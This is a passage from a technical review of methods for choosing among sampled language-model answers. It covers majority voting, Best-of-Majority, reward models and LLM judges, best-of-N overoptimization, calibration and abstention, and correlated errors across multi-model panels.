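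For Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer tokens predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong answer when it was on. Weighting replies by that probability would therefore have favoured wrong ones when reasoning was on. Althoubi's pools contained only eight replies, so a filter that keeps the top 10% of several hundred could still do better. Comparing such a filter with a plain vote on questions with known answers would show whether it helps.

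Early stopping saves money but does not raise the limit. With a budget of 16 replies, a user can stop as soon as the leading answer is ahead by more votes than there are replies left. If the first nine replies agree, the other seven cannot change the result, so the user gets the same answer but pays for only nine replies. Looser rules stop once agreement is high, with a small risk that the leader would have changed. Filtering by confidence during generation saves more, because the software can abandon a reply before the model finishes it.

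Stopping early would also avoid some of the harm on questions like Question 1, if the user knew which questions those were. Bahuguna tried to identify them with three signals that need no answer key, including how much the replies agreed, but according to Althoubi all three failed.

### Best-of-Majority

Frequency can also be used only to decide which answers to consider. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) discards every answer whose share of the replies is below a threshold. A reward model then scores the remaining answers, and the method returns the highest-scoring one, or the top k if the user may submit several.

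The filter protects against reward models that are accurate on average but badly misjudge rare answers. Suppose a reward model's squared error, averaged over the language model's replies, is 0.001. The squared error on an answer that makes up 10% of the replies has a weight of one tenth in that average, so the error on its score can be at most √(0.001/0.1), or 0.1. An answer that makes up 0.1% of the replies could have an error of 1, enough to turn the worst possible score into the best. Choosing the highest score from an unfiltered pool becomes riskier as the pool grows, because a larger pool contains more rare answers and any of them might have a greatly inflated score.

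For Question 1, the theory's recommended threshold is three quarters of the correct answer's probability, or 0.15. With enough replies, the filter removes the nine rare wrong answers and leaves the correct answer and the common wrong one. The reward model then compares two answers instead of eleven, and can pick the correct one even though that answer would lose the vote. In practice, nobody knows the correct answer's probability beforehand. If the threshold is too high, the filter removes the correct answer and the reward model can't select it.

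Di and colleagues' main theorem covers the case in which the user submits k answers and succeeds if any of them is correct. Let p be the probability of the correct answer, ε² the reward model's average squared error, and δ its error on the correct answer. With a suitable threshold and enough replies, the probability that all k answers are wrong is at most

δ + constant × √(ε² / (pk))

Submitting four answers instead of one halves the second term but leaves δ unchanged. There is also a proof that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Voting has no such guarantee, because it fails with any number of replies if k wrong answers are each more common than the correct one.

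The theorem requires a large pool, about 500 replies when p = 0.2, ε² = 0.01 and one answer is submitted. If several answers are submitted (k > 1), someone else still has to recognise the correct one, so the result is then about making a good shortlist. A shortlist of two would be enough for Question 1, where the correct answer is the second most common.

Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority with Qwen3-4B on AIME problems from 2024, using pools of 100 to 2,000 replies. Choosing by reward alone tended to do worse as the pool grew, and voting did poorly throughout. Best-of-Majority held roughly steady and beat both from 200 replies upwards, most clearly for small k. In a pool of 2,000, an answer needed only 11 replies to pass the filter. On GSM8K, an older 1.5-billion-parameter model did no better with the filter than with the reward model alone.

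### Reading a vote without the answer key

A user can calculate the margin, the number of distinct answers and the stability of the result from the replies alone. The margin is the leading answer's votes minus the runner-up's. A rough test of the lead is whether the margin exceeds twice the square root of their combined votes. With seven votes to three, the margin is 4 and the threshold is 6.3, so more replies could easily change the result. With 35 votes to 20, the margin is 15 and the threshold is 14.8, so the leader is probably the modal answer. But it may still be incorrect. In a hundred replies to Question 1, the top two answers also average 35 and 20 votes, and the leader is wrong.

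High agreement among replies does not prove that an answer is correct. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its replies agreed. The percentage is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs and the exact model version was not recorded. The study also found that part of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from a preference for certain option positions. Shuffling the options between replies, as in the test for guessing, removes that part.

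The number of distinct answers is most useful when it is high. If 16 replies contain ten different answers, the model has no settled answer, and the most common one may have only two or three votes. A low number is harder to interpret, because the model may be repeating a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B produced 522 distinct answers across MATH-500 with reasoning switched off and 339 with it switched on, but its wrong answers also became more concentrated. A cut-off that works for one setting may fail for the other, so users should choose it separately for each model and setting, using questions with known answers.

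To check whether a vote is stable, the user can recompute it on random halves of the pool or track the leading answer as replies come in. If the leader keeps changing, more replies may settle the vote. If it has stayed the same from the 20th reply to the 60th, another hundred probably won't change it, even if it is wrong, and the money is better spent on a different kind of evidence, such as a program that calculates the answer. Ma and Zhang's results give some reason to check again even after a vote has settled. When the original vote was wrong, eight new replies most often failed to agree sufficiently on any answer. From that, the user can at least tell that the question needs another method.

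## Selecting with reward models and language-model judges

When a vote has settled on a wrong answer, more votes won't help, so selecting the right one requires judging what the replies say. Without an exact check, this requires a *scorer*, a model that rates or compares replies. A scorer helps only if it adds information that the samples lack.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* proves this with the toy case described earlier, in which a model proposes one of ten actions at random and a hidden fact makes one of them bad. A useful judge comparing actions 3 and 7 would pick action 7 more than half the time when action 3 is bad, and action 3 more than half the time when action 7 is bad. But the samples look the same in both cases, so the judge picks action 7 equally often in both. Its accuracies in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, so they can't both be above 50%,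 however many samples the judge sees.

The missing information can come from training on labelled replies, from running code or from background material. The same paper tests background material on SWE-bench Verified. The patches, written by Qwen3.6-27B, were fixed, so any gain came from better selection. When the judge could read the code repository, its accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong patch rose from 54% to 59%, counting ties as half right. The share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%; an oracle selector would have reached 79.2%.

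### Types of scorer

| Scorer | Input | Output | Work for N replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | Question and one reply | One number for the whole reply | N passes over the text |
| Process reward model | Question and one reply, split into steps | A number for each step | N passes, and a rule for combining the steps |
| Judge that writes a critique | Question and one reply | A written assessment and a grade | N generated texts |
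| Pairwise tournament | Question and two replies | The better reply | N − 1 comparisons for a knockout, N(N − 1)/2 for all pairs |
| Self-check | The model's own replies | Any of the above | As for the method used, without a second model |

An *outcome reward model* is usually a language model further trained on replies labelled right or wrong. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) trained one on 31,701 solutions to geometry problems. It reads a problem and a solution, and its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes" rather than "No". Scoring takes little compute because the model generates no text. Outcome reward models typically fail by losing accuracy on unfamiliar material. Yue and Qu's model scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one about 90% of the time on familiar problems and 82% on a harder set, though a different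 model had written some of the solutions.

A *process reward model* rates each step of a solution, so it can catch a wrong derivation that ends in the right number. The solution's overall score depends on how the ratings are combined. Ten steps rated 0.95 each give a score of 0.60 if the ratings are multiplied and 0.95 if the lowest is used. Multiplying therefore penalises long solutions even when every step is sound. Training data for these models are more expensive because each step needs a label.

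Rating a step can be harder than checking a finished answer, so a reliable final check doesn't guarantee a reliable check of each step. *Inference-Time Amplification* gives an example from logic. A puzzle counts as solved if switch A is on or if a certain complicated formula is true. Anyone can quickly check a complete set of switch positions. But to judge the step "leave switch A off", the scorer has to know whether any setting of the other switches makes the formula true, and there is no known fast, general method for finding that out.

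A *judge* that writes a critique can work through a reply before grading it, which may take as many tokens as writing the reply. Its grades are often generous and coarse. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models graded their own replies from 1 to 10, and every model gave 10 most often. Such grades produce ties. On GSM-Plus, a set of mathematics word problems, *Inference-Time Amplification* found a tie for the top grade in 56% of pools of two replies and 93% of pools of eight.

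Pairwise comparison breaks such ties. On the same problems, it recovered 77–80% of the gap between a single reply and the oracle at every pool size tested, while grading replies one at a time recovered less and less as the pool grew. With eight replies, a knockout tournament takes seven comparisons and comparing every pair takes 28. Judges commonly favor whichever reply comes first. Song and colleagues found that they chose the first reply 56% of the time on average, a mild bias that the user can reduce by asking twice with the order swapped.

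A comparison that is slightly better than chance can still be useful, because a majority of repeated votes can be more accurate than a single vote. If each vote is independently right 59% of the time, a majority of about 80 votes picks the better reply 95% of the time. At 54%, that takes about 420 votes. However, votes by one model are rarely independent, and if a judge is wrong more often than right on a pair, repetition makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

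*Inference-Time Amplification* gets its strongest result by combining grading with comparisons. GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model, wrote eight patches for each SWE-bench Verified issue. Critics removed the patches they judged faulty, and comparisons chose among the rest. This solved 76.4% of the issues, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt and 79.0% for an oracle that always picks a passing patch if there is one. Most of the gain took only one vote per pair, which reached 75.5% at $0.97 per issue. Three votes reached 76.2% at $1.10. Of the issues that the full method missed, 89% had no passing patch among the eight, so better judging could not have solved them. An issue counts as solved when the patch passes the benchmark's tests, many of which OpenAI found faulty, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

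### Best-of-N and exploitable errors

The simplest way to use a scorer is *best-of-N*, which draws N replies, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one. As noted for Best-of-Majority, drawing more replies makes it more likely that at least one wrong reply gets far too high a score.

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and a scorer gives every correct reply 0.90 and nearly every wrong reply 0.30. One reply in 1,000 is wrong but scores 0.99, perhaps because it falsely claims to have checked its result. This scorer ranks a correct reply above a wrong one 99.9% of the time.

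| Replies (N) | Coverage | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 88% |
| 25 | over 99% | 97% |
| 100 | over 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 37% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | under 1% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that as the number of replies grows, best-of-N's accuracy on a question approaches the share of correct replies among those with the highest possible score. In this example that share is zero. Reward models are usually advertised by their average ranking accuracy, which reveals little about this share.

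Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how fast the damage can grow. Let ε² be the scorer's mean squared error over the model's replies, where a correct reply should score 1 and a wrong one 0. Best-of-N can return a particular reply at most N times as often as the model writes it, because it has only N chances to draw it. The mean squared error over *returned* replies is therefore at most Nε². When replies are simply right or wrong and a fraction p of them are right, their bound on the probability of a wrong answer becomes, leaving out constant factors,

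e^(−Np) + √(Nε²)

As N grows, the first term, roughly the chance that the pool holds no correct reply, shrinks quickly, while the second, the loss from the scorer's errors, keeps growing. With p = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.17 for ten replies, 0.06 for 25, 0.10 for 100 and 0.32 for 1,000. The best N is near log(1/ε)/p, which is about 23 in this example.

This is an upper bound, and many scorers will do better. But Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows like √(Nε²), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible method even with an ideal N. In the general case, which includes replies of varying quality, its loss can shrink only as ε^(2/3), while the best method achieves ε. For ε = 0.01, these losses are about 0.046 and 0.01, again ignoring constants.

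Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of replies from the degree of caution. It gives each reply a weight of

max(0, (score − λ) / β)

and returns a reply at random with probability proportional to its weight. The user sets β, and the algorithm chooses the cut-off λ so that the average weight over the model's replies is 1. A high score then makes a reply more likely to win but no longer guarantees it. In the example above with β = 0.1, λ comes to 0.40. Correct replies get a weight of 4.97 and the overrated ones 5.87. Since correct replies are 200 times as common, the method is right 99.4% of the time, and further replies do not lower that figure.

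In Huang and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of the alternative levelled off. The user still has to choose β, and the ideal value depends on the scorer's error, which is usually unknown. Best-of-Majority, described earlier, addresses the same problem by removing rare answers before scoring. Both methods rely on the scorer's worst errors being on rare replies, and neither helps with a common mistake that the scorer rates highly.

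### Correct answers that appear only once

Rare replies are hard for any selector because a rare reply may be the wrong answer that the scorer overrates most or the only correct answer in the pool. Yue and Qu's geometry study shows how often selection fails on them. A further-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 16 solutions to each problem. Yue and Qu compared a plain vote, best-of-N with their outcome reward model, and a *verifier-weighted vote*, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer.

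| | First hard set (184 problems) | Harder set (441 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 79.4% | 68.9% |
| Plain vote | 42.9% | 33.6% |
| Best-of-N | 52.2% | 36.5% |
| Verifier-weighted vote | 53.4% | 38.0% |
| Share of the distance from plain vote to coverage recovered by the weighted vote | 28.9% | 12.5% |

An existing geometry solver had solved all the problems in the first set but only 35 in the second. The difference in problems may not fully explain the drop from 28.9% to 12.5%, because differently trained versions of the model produced the two sets of solutions. These percentages also aren't comparable with the 78% recovered in the software experiment, which uses a single reply as its baseline. With that baseline, the weighted vote recovers about 31% on the harder set, still much less than 78%.

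Most of the loss is on problems where the correct answer is rare:

| Correct solutions among 16 | Best-of-N | Verifier-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Two | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| Three or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When one solution in 16 is correct, a random ranking would put it first 6.25% of the time. The reward model did so about 15% of the time, so its scores contain some information, but far too little to select the correct solution reliably. The weighted vote does worse than best-of-N here because it also depends on how many solutions share an answer. Suppose one correct solution scores 0.9 and four wrong ones with the same answer score 0.5 each. Best-of-N picks the correct answer, but the weighted vote picks the wrong one because its scores add up to 2.0. With three or more correct solutions, adding up the scores averages out some of the reward model's mistakes, and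 the weighted vote does better than best-of-N.

This explains why the extra coverage improved selection so little. Going from eight solutions to 16 raised coverage on the harder set from 60.3% to 68.9%, but raised the weighted vote's accuracy only from 37.9% to 38.0%. A 14-billion-parameter generator raised coverage by 2.8 points and the weighted vote's accuracy by 0.6, a gain indistinguishable from zero. Newly covered problems tend to have few correct solutions among the samples, and selectors do worst on those problems.

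Yue and Qu also tried to improve the scorer, but no change helped consistently. A 32-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on the first set by 4.2 points. Training the reward model to rank whole groups of solutions raised accuracy by 4.9 points on part of the harder set but lowered it by 9.2 points on the first.

Finally, they had GPT-5.4 check two derivations for each of 195 covered problems, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer, without telling it which was which. It judged only 12 of the derivations with correct answers to be supported by the premises, rejected 181, and was uncertain about two. It rejected all 195 derivations with wrong answers. People agreed with it on all 20 verdicts that they reviewed, though about 12% of its rejections concerned facts that the text description of the diagram left open. The check was nearly useless for choosing an answer because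 both derivations got the same verdict in 177 of the 195 pairs. Many of the correct answers may have been accidents of the kind discussed earlier, so part of the selection gap here may not be worth closing.

### When recognising an answer is easier than producing it

A model can check its own replies only if it is better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. Song and colleagues measure this as the *generation–verification gap*. They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained to follow instructions. For each question, they drew 128 replies, had a model score them, and discarded those with low scores. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining replies minus the accuracy of all of them. A positive gap means the scores help identify correct replies.

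The result depended heavily on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time. Filtering changed this by less than 0.3 points, and no Qwen-2 model gained a full point. Checking who wrote a book requires the same memory as naming the author, so a model that lacks the fact fails at both. Gekhman and colleagues' probes on hidden states, which also chose among factual answers, gained only a few points over greedy decoding.

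Sudoku should be easier to check than to solve, because solving a puzzle takes search, while checking a solution only requires looking at each row, column and box. On four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, but it did not help the three smaller models. A particular model can therefore be unable to check a task that is easy to check in principle. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked sudoku.

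On mathematics word problems, the smallest models also gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. With a suitable scoring method, larger models removed a bigger share of their errors. When one model checked another's answers, the gain was larger with a stronger checker and smaller with a stronger writer, whose remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A better writer may therefore need a better checker to keep the same gain. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones can probably check more kinds of task.

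Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, argue for verification without assuming that it is easier than generation. They compare two ways of using n training examples to help a model solve problems within a budget of H tokens. The examples are either successful expert solutions for the model to imitate or the model's own attempts, marked right or wrong. In their worst case, imitation falls short of the best achievable result by at least about H/√n, while using marked attempts falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the difference between these shortfalls grows like √H.

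The proof requires a model whose attempts vary a lot and are fairly often better than its average. Setlur and colleagues found that this was true of the models they checked. They also found that simple best-of-N search beat S1, a model trained by imitation, over a range of token budgets. The argument supports collecting correctness labels, for training or for search, but it doesn't show which scorer to use on answers that have already been generated.

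### Combining weak scorers

Combining scorers with different weaknesses can correct some of their individual errors. Song and colleagues kept only the replies that passed every one of several checks by the same model. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three scoring methods had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately and 3.7 points when combined. But requiring replies to pass every check rejects more correct ones as checks are added. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of correct replies, independently of the others, eight checks together reject 34% of them.

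Weighting the scorers avoids such vetoes. If their errors are independent, a scorer with accuracy a should get a weight of log(a/(1 − a)). A scorer that is right 80% of the time then has a weight of 1.39, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so four of the weaker scorers can overrule the stronger one but two cannot. It is hard to estimate the accuracies and to allow for shared errors, which the next section discusses for panels of judges.

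Weaver, a 2025 method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines many weak scorers into a single score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested it on pools of 4 to 64 replies by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The reply with the highest Weaver score was correct on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for replies selected by language-model judges. On GPQA's science questions, Weaver did worse, reaching about 43% compared with 46–49% for a single judgment per reply, so a combination that works well on one subject needs testing again on another.

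### Dividing a budget between samples and judgments

Each judgment uses money that could go toward another reply. If a judgment costs as much as a reply, a budget for 64 replies could instead cover 32 replies with one judgment each, 16 with three each, or six with nine each. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* works out which split is best when the system accepts each reply that most of its judgments favor, then returns one of the accepted replies at random.

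A majority vote among judges exaggerates whatever most of them think. If a wrong answer gets past a randomly chosen judge 30% of the time, a majority of nine accepts it 10% of the time. If it gets past 70% of the time, the majority accepts it 90% of the time. By the condition given earlier for repeated checks, extra judgments make accepted replies less trustworthy if they multiply the acceptance of wrong replies by more than the acceptance of correct ones. Both outcomes occurred with eight judges on the Llama replies:

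| Nine judgments instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct replies | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong replies | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in accuracy, same number of replies | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges mostly confirmed the mistakes. On GPQA, extra judgments removed wrong answers and helped most in large pools.

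The last row doesn't count the judgments toward the budget. When judgments and samples shared one budget, always using nine judgments per reply scored 1.7 points below the best split on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one judgment per reply scored 0.1 and 2.6 points below. Nine per reply was therefore worse than one even on GPQA, where judgments are worth part of the budget.

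No fixed rule did well everywhere, so the paper's method chooses the split from a trial run. The trial uses half the questions, with 32 labelled replies each, to estimate how often the model is right and how often the judges accept right and wrong replies. The method then uses these estimates to calculate the expected accuracy of each split. On the other half, its best version came within 0.1 points of the best split on both benchmarks. The method worked best when it kept the estimates for each question separate. Averaging the judges' error rates over all questions doubled the predicted benefit of extra judgments on GPQA, because the judges' accuracy varied with question difficulty.

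With this kind of selector, sampling can stop at the first accepted reply, since later accepted replies are no more trustworthy. On programming problems where public tests were used to check replies, stopping early gave nearly the same accuracy with 5–25% less compute. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised accuracy by about 0.6 points.

### Calibration and abstention

A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being correct only if someone has checked the scorer against known answers. To *calibrate* a scorer, a user has it score replies to questions with an answer key and records how often the replies with each score are right.

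The trial has to use the same selector and the same number of replies as the finished system. In the invented example above, 99.5% of replies that score 0.9 or more are correct, because overrated replies are rare. But only 37% of the replies that best-of-N returns from pools of 1,000 are correct, although practically all of them score 0.9 or more. A threshold based on single replies would accept almost all of the incorrect ones. The trial should therefore run the whole procedure on each labelled question and record only the score and correctness of the reply it returns.

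Calibration also needs to be redone when the generator changes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used 19 reward models to score wrong answers from an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With the same threshold for both Llama models, 16 of the reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. After the researchers reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine reward models did so, about as many as expected by chance.

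A calibrated score lets a system *abstain*, or return no answer, when the best reply is probably wrong. Best-of-N always returns an answer, so it was wrong on the 31% of pools in Yue and Qu's harder set that contained no correct one. Under the earlier rule for penalties, if an error loses c points, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above c/(c + 1).

When abstaining counts as failure, a strict threshold can lower the success rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* used a language model to check patches written by a coding agent. With one patch per issue, rejecting those that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the rejected patches were correct and there was no second attempt. The method from the trial run used no threshold for one patch, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

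The best scores for abstaining may not be the best for selecting. In the same experiment, a correct patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different issues and 75% of the time when they came from the same issue. Part of the score therefore reflected how easy the issue was. That part can't help choose between patches for the same issue, but it may help recognise issues where every patch is wrong.

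The check of geometry derivations could also serve this purpose, though nobody has tested it. GPT-5.4 approved 12 of the 195 derivations with correct answers and none of the 195 with wrong ones. A system that answered only when a derivation was approved would rarely answer, but it might seldom be wrong. However, the true approval rate for wrong answers could still be about 1.5%, since only 195 were checked. In a pool where wrong solutions greatly outnumber correct ones, that rate would make many of the accepted answers wrong.

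The number of labelled questions limits the accuracy a user can guarantee. If a system answers 100 of them and gets 90 right, its true accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. A user who tries many thresholds and keeps the one that performs best should confirm it on fresh questions, since it may have done well by chance.

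## Selecting among answers from different models

Suppose four models answer the same question, and two give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 18. A plain vote would return 12, but a plain vote is harder to justify with four models than with four samples from one model. Samples from one model all have the same success rate on the question. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Majority Voting* that equal votes are the best rule in that case, if errors are independent and all wrong answers are equally likely. Different models have different success rates, so the strongest model's vote should count for more. They also share some of their errors, so two models that agree may be making the same mistake.

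Raw confidence scores are an unreliable way to choose between answers from different models, because each model has its own scale. If Model A's answers at a confidence of 0.9 are right 70% of the time and Model B's at 0.7 are right 85% of the time, picking the more confident answer means picking the one less likely to be right. The user has to calibrate each model separately before comparing their scores.

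### How many votes a panel is worth

To measure shared errors, mark each model's answer to every question in a test set as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate these marks for each pair of models. Let ρ be the average correlation over all pairs. If the marks have variance v, the average of n models' marks has variance

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With independent errors the variance would be v/n, so the panel is as noisy as a panel of

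n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. This is its *effective number of votes*. It can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models join.

Different models tend to have low success rates on the same questions, so their errors are correlated across questions even though their replies to any one question are independent. For example, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH problems.

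*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main dataset, MNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average ρ was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Five of the models would have been equivalent to almost 2.0.

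Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same error rates, allowing for the difficulty of each item, would have produced a correct majority about 94% of the time. The actual majority was correct 72.0% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, and majorities with any dissent 63.1%. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine votes were only as informative as 2.7 independent votes.

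Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two replies in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set for judges:

| Panel | Average accuracy | ρ | Effective votes | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
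| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Adding weaker models to a larger frontier panel raised the effective number of votes to 3.8, but the vote was less accurate than that of the three strong models. The effective number of votes measures how much independent information the panel holds, and a panel of independent models can still do badly if the models are inaccurate. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed panel scored highest, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three strong models.

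### Which models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard with more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

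This captures whether models give the *same* wrong answer, which the correlation ρ misses because it depends only on whether both are wrong. A vote is most likely to fail when models share a wrong answer, since differing wrong answers seldom win.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that covers all questions and corrects for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

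CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would be wrong on 4%. They would choose the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so they would agree by chance on 65.3% of the questions. If they give the same answer on 75%, CAPA is 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option, not only their final choices.

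Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks, and harder questions explained little of the rise. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the HELM data, having the same developer raised agreement on errors by 2.2 points, with accuracy held constant. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised agreement by about 5.5 points.

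Choosing models from different companies protects less against shared errors than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07. Nobody has established the cause, though overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause.

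### What a second model can rescue

Take a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a second with 0.6. The second can help only on questions where the first is wrong and the second is right, which Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, calls the rescue set. If p is the stronger model's accuracy and q the weaker one's, its size is

q(1 − p)(1 − φ)

Here φ is an adjusted correlation. It is 0 if the models' correct answers are independent and 1 if the stronger model is right on every question that the weaker one gets right. In the example, both models would be right on 48% of the questions if their correct answers were independent, and they can both be right on at most 60%. If both are right on 54%, halfway between, φ is 0.5.

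| | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Second model right, first wrong (rescue) | 12% | 6% |
| First model right, second wrong (damage) | 32% | 26% |
| Accuracy of a perfect selector | 92% | 86% |
| Accuracy if a coin flip decides disagreements | 70% | 70% |

The damage set is always larger than the rescue set by the difference in accuracy, which is 20 points here. A rule that picks each model's answer equally often therefore scores 10 points lower than the first model alone, whatever the correlation.

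Adding voters doesn't necessarily solve this. On a question with two possible answers, independent models with accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 produce a correct majority 74.4% of the time, less often than the first model alone is correct. Three independent models at 0.8 reach 89.6%, and adding two at 0.6 lowers that to 86.9%. Ai and colleagues saw the same effect with real models. When they went from four fairly strong models to eight by adding a weaker one from each family, the accuracy of a plain vote fell on all three of their datasets, by 0.8 to 2.1 points.

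Ali measured how much of the rescue set a real vote captures, using ten open models with 20 to 31 billion parameters and 24 replies per model to each question. The vote gave 60% of the total weight to the stronger model's replies and 40% to the weaker model's. The stronger model's answer therefore always won when its replies all agreed, but the weaker model's answer could win when they were split. On 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, this vote captured about a third of the rescue set and lost about a sixth of the damage set.

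At those rates, the pair with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6 would lose about one point if φ were 0 and about two if it were 0.5. A second model with an accuracy of 0.78 and φ of 0.5 would add about one point. The rates are averages over Ali's 45 pairs, so these estimates are rough, but they show why a small difference in accuracy matters so much.

The gains were correspondingly small. On SuperGPQA, 20 of the 45 pairs beat their stronger member, by at most 2.7 points. On GPQA-Diamond 11 pairs did, and on 98 digital-forensics questions seven did. Combining the two most accurate models gained 1.5 points on SuperGPQA, but on GPQA-Diamond every weight given to the second model made the result worse. Even these gains came with twice as many replies per question, 48 for a pair and 24 for a single model.

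### Weighted and "surprisingly popular" votes

The logarithmic weights described earlier for scorers also suit models with independent errors. Ai and colleagues prove that on questions with K options, the best weight for a model with accuracy x is log((K − 1)x/(1 − x)). With these weights, two models with accuracy 0.6 can't outvote one with accuracy 0.8 on two-option questions, which removes the loss in the three-model example.

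Someone without an answer key can't calculate these weights directly. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies from how often the models agreed with one another, on the principle that accurate models agree more often than inaccurate ones. Kohli instead used known answers and weighted each vote by the model's accuracy. The table shows the results of both as differences from the best single model:

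| Dataset | Best single model | Plain vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: MNLI | 71.8% | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Kohli: SNLI | 84.2% | −6.5 | −6.5 |
| Kohli: AlphaNLI | 91.2% | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Kohli: RewardBench | 95.5% | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Ai: UltraFeedback (preferences) | 73.1% | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Ai: MMLU | 91.0% | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| Ai: ARMMAN (health programme dropouts) | 85.3% | −0.1 | +0.5 |

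Kohli's weights were nearly equal. On MNLI, the most accurate model had only about 1.1 times the weight of the least accurate, so weighting rarely changed the result of the vote. The logarithmic formula would have separated the models more. However, Kohli also tried Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates each voter's error pattern without an answer key, and it scored at least 1.1 points below the best single model on all four datasets. Models that share mistakes agree often, so a method that infers accuracy from agreement may overestimate their accuracy.

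The *surprisingly popular* rule, which comes from research on human crowds, picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters expected. If most people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who know that it is Harrisburg will probably expect to be outvoted. Harrisburg then gets more votes than predicted and wins, even with a minority of the votes.

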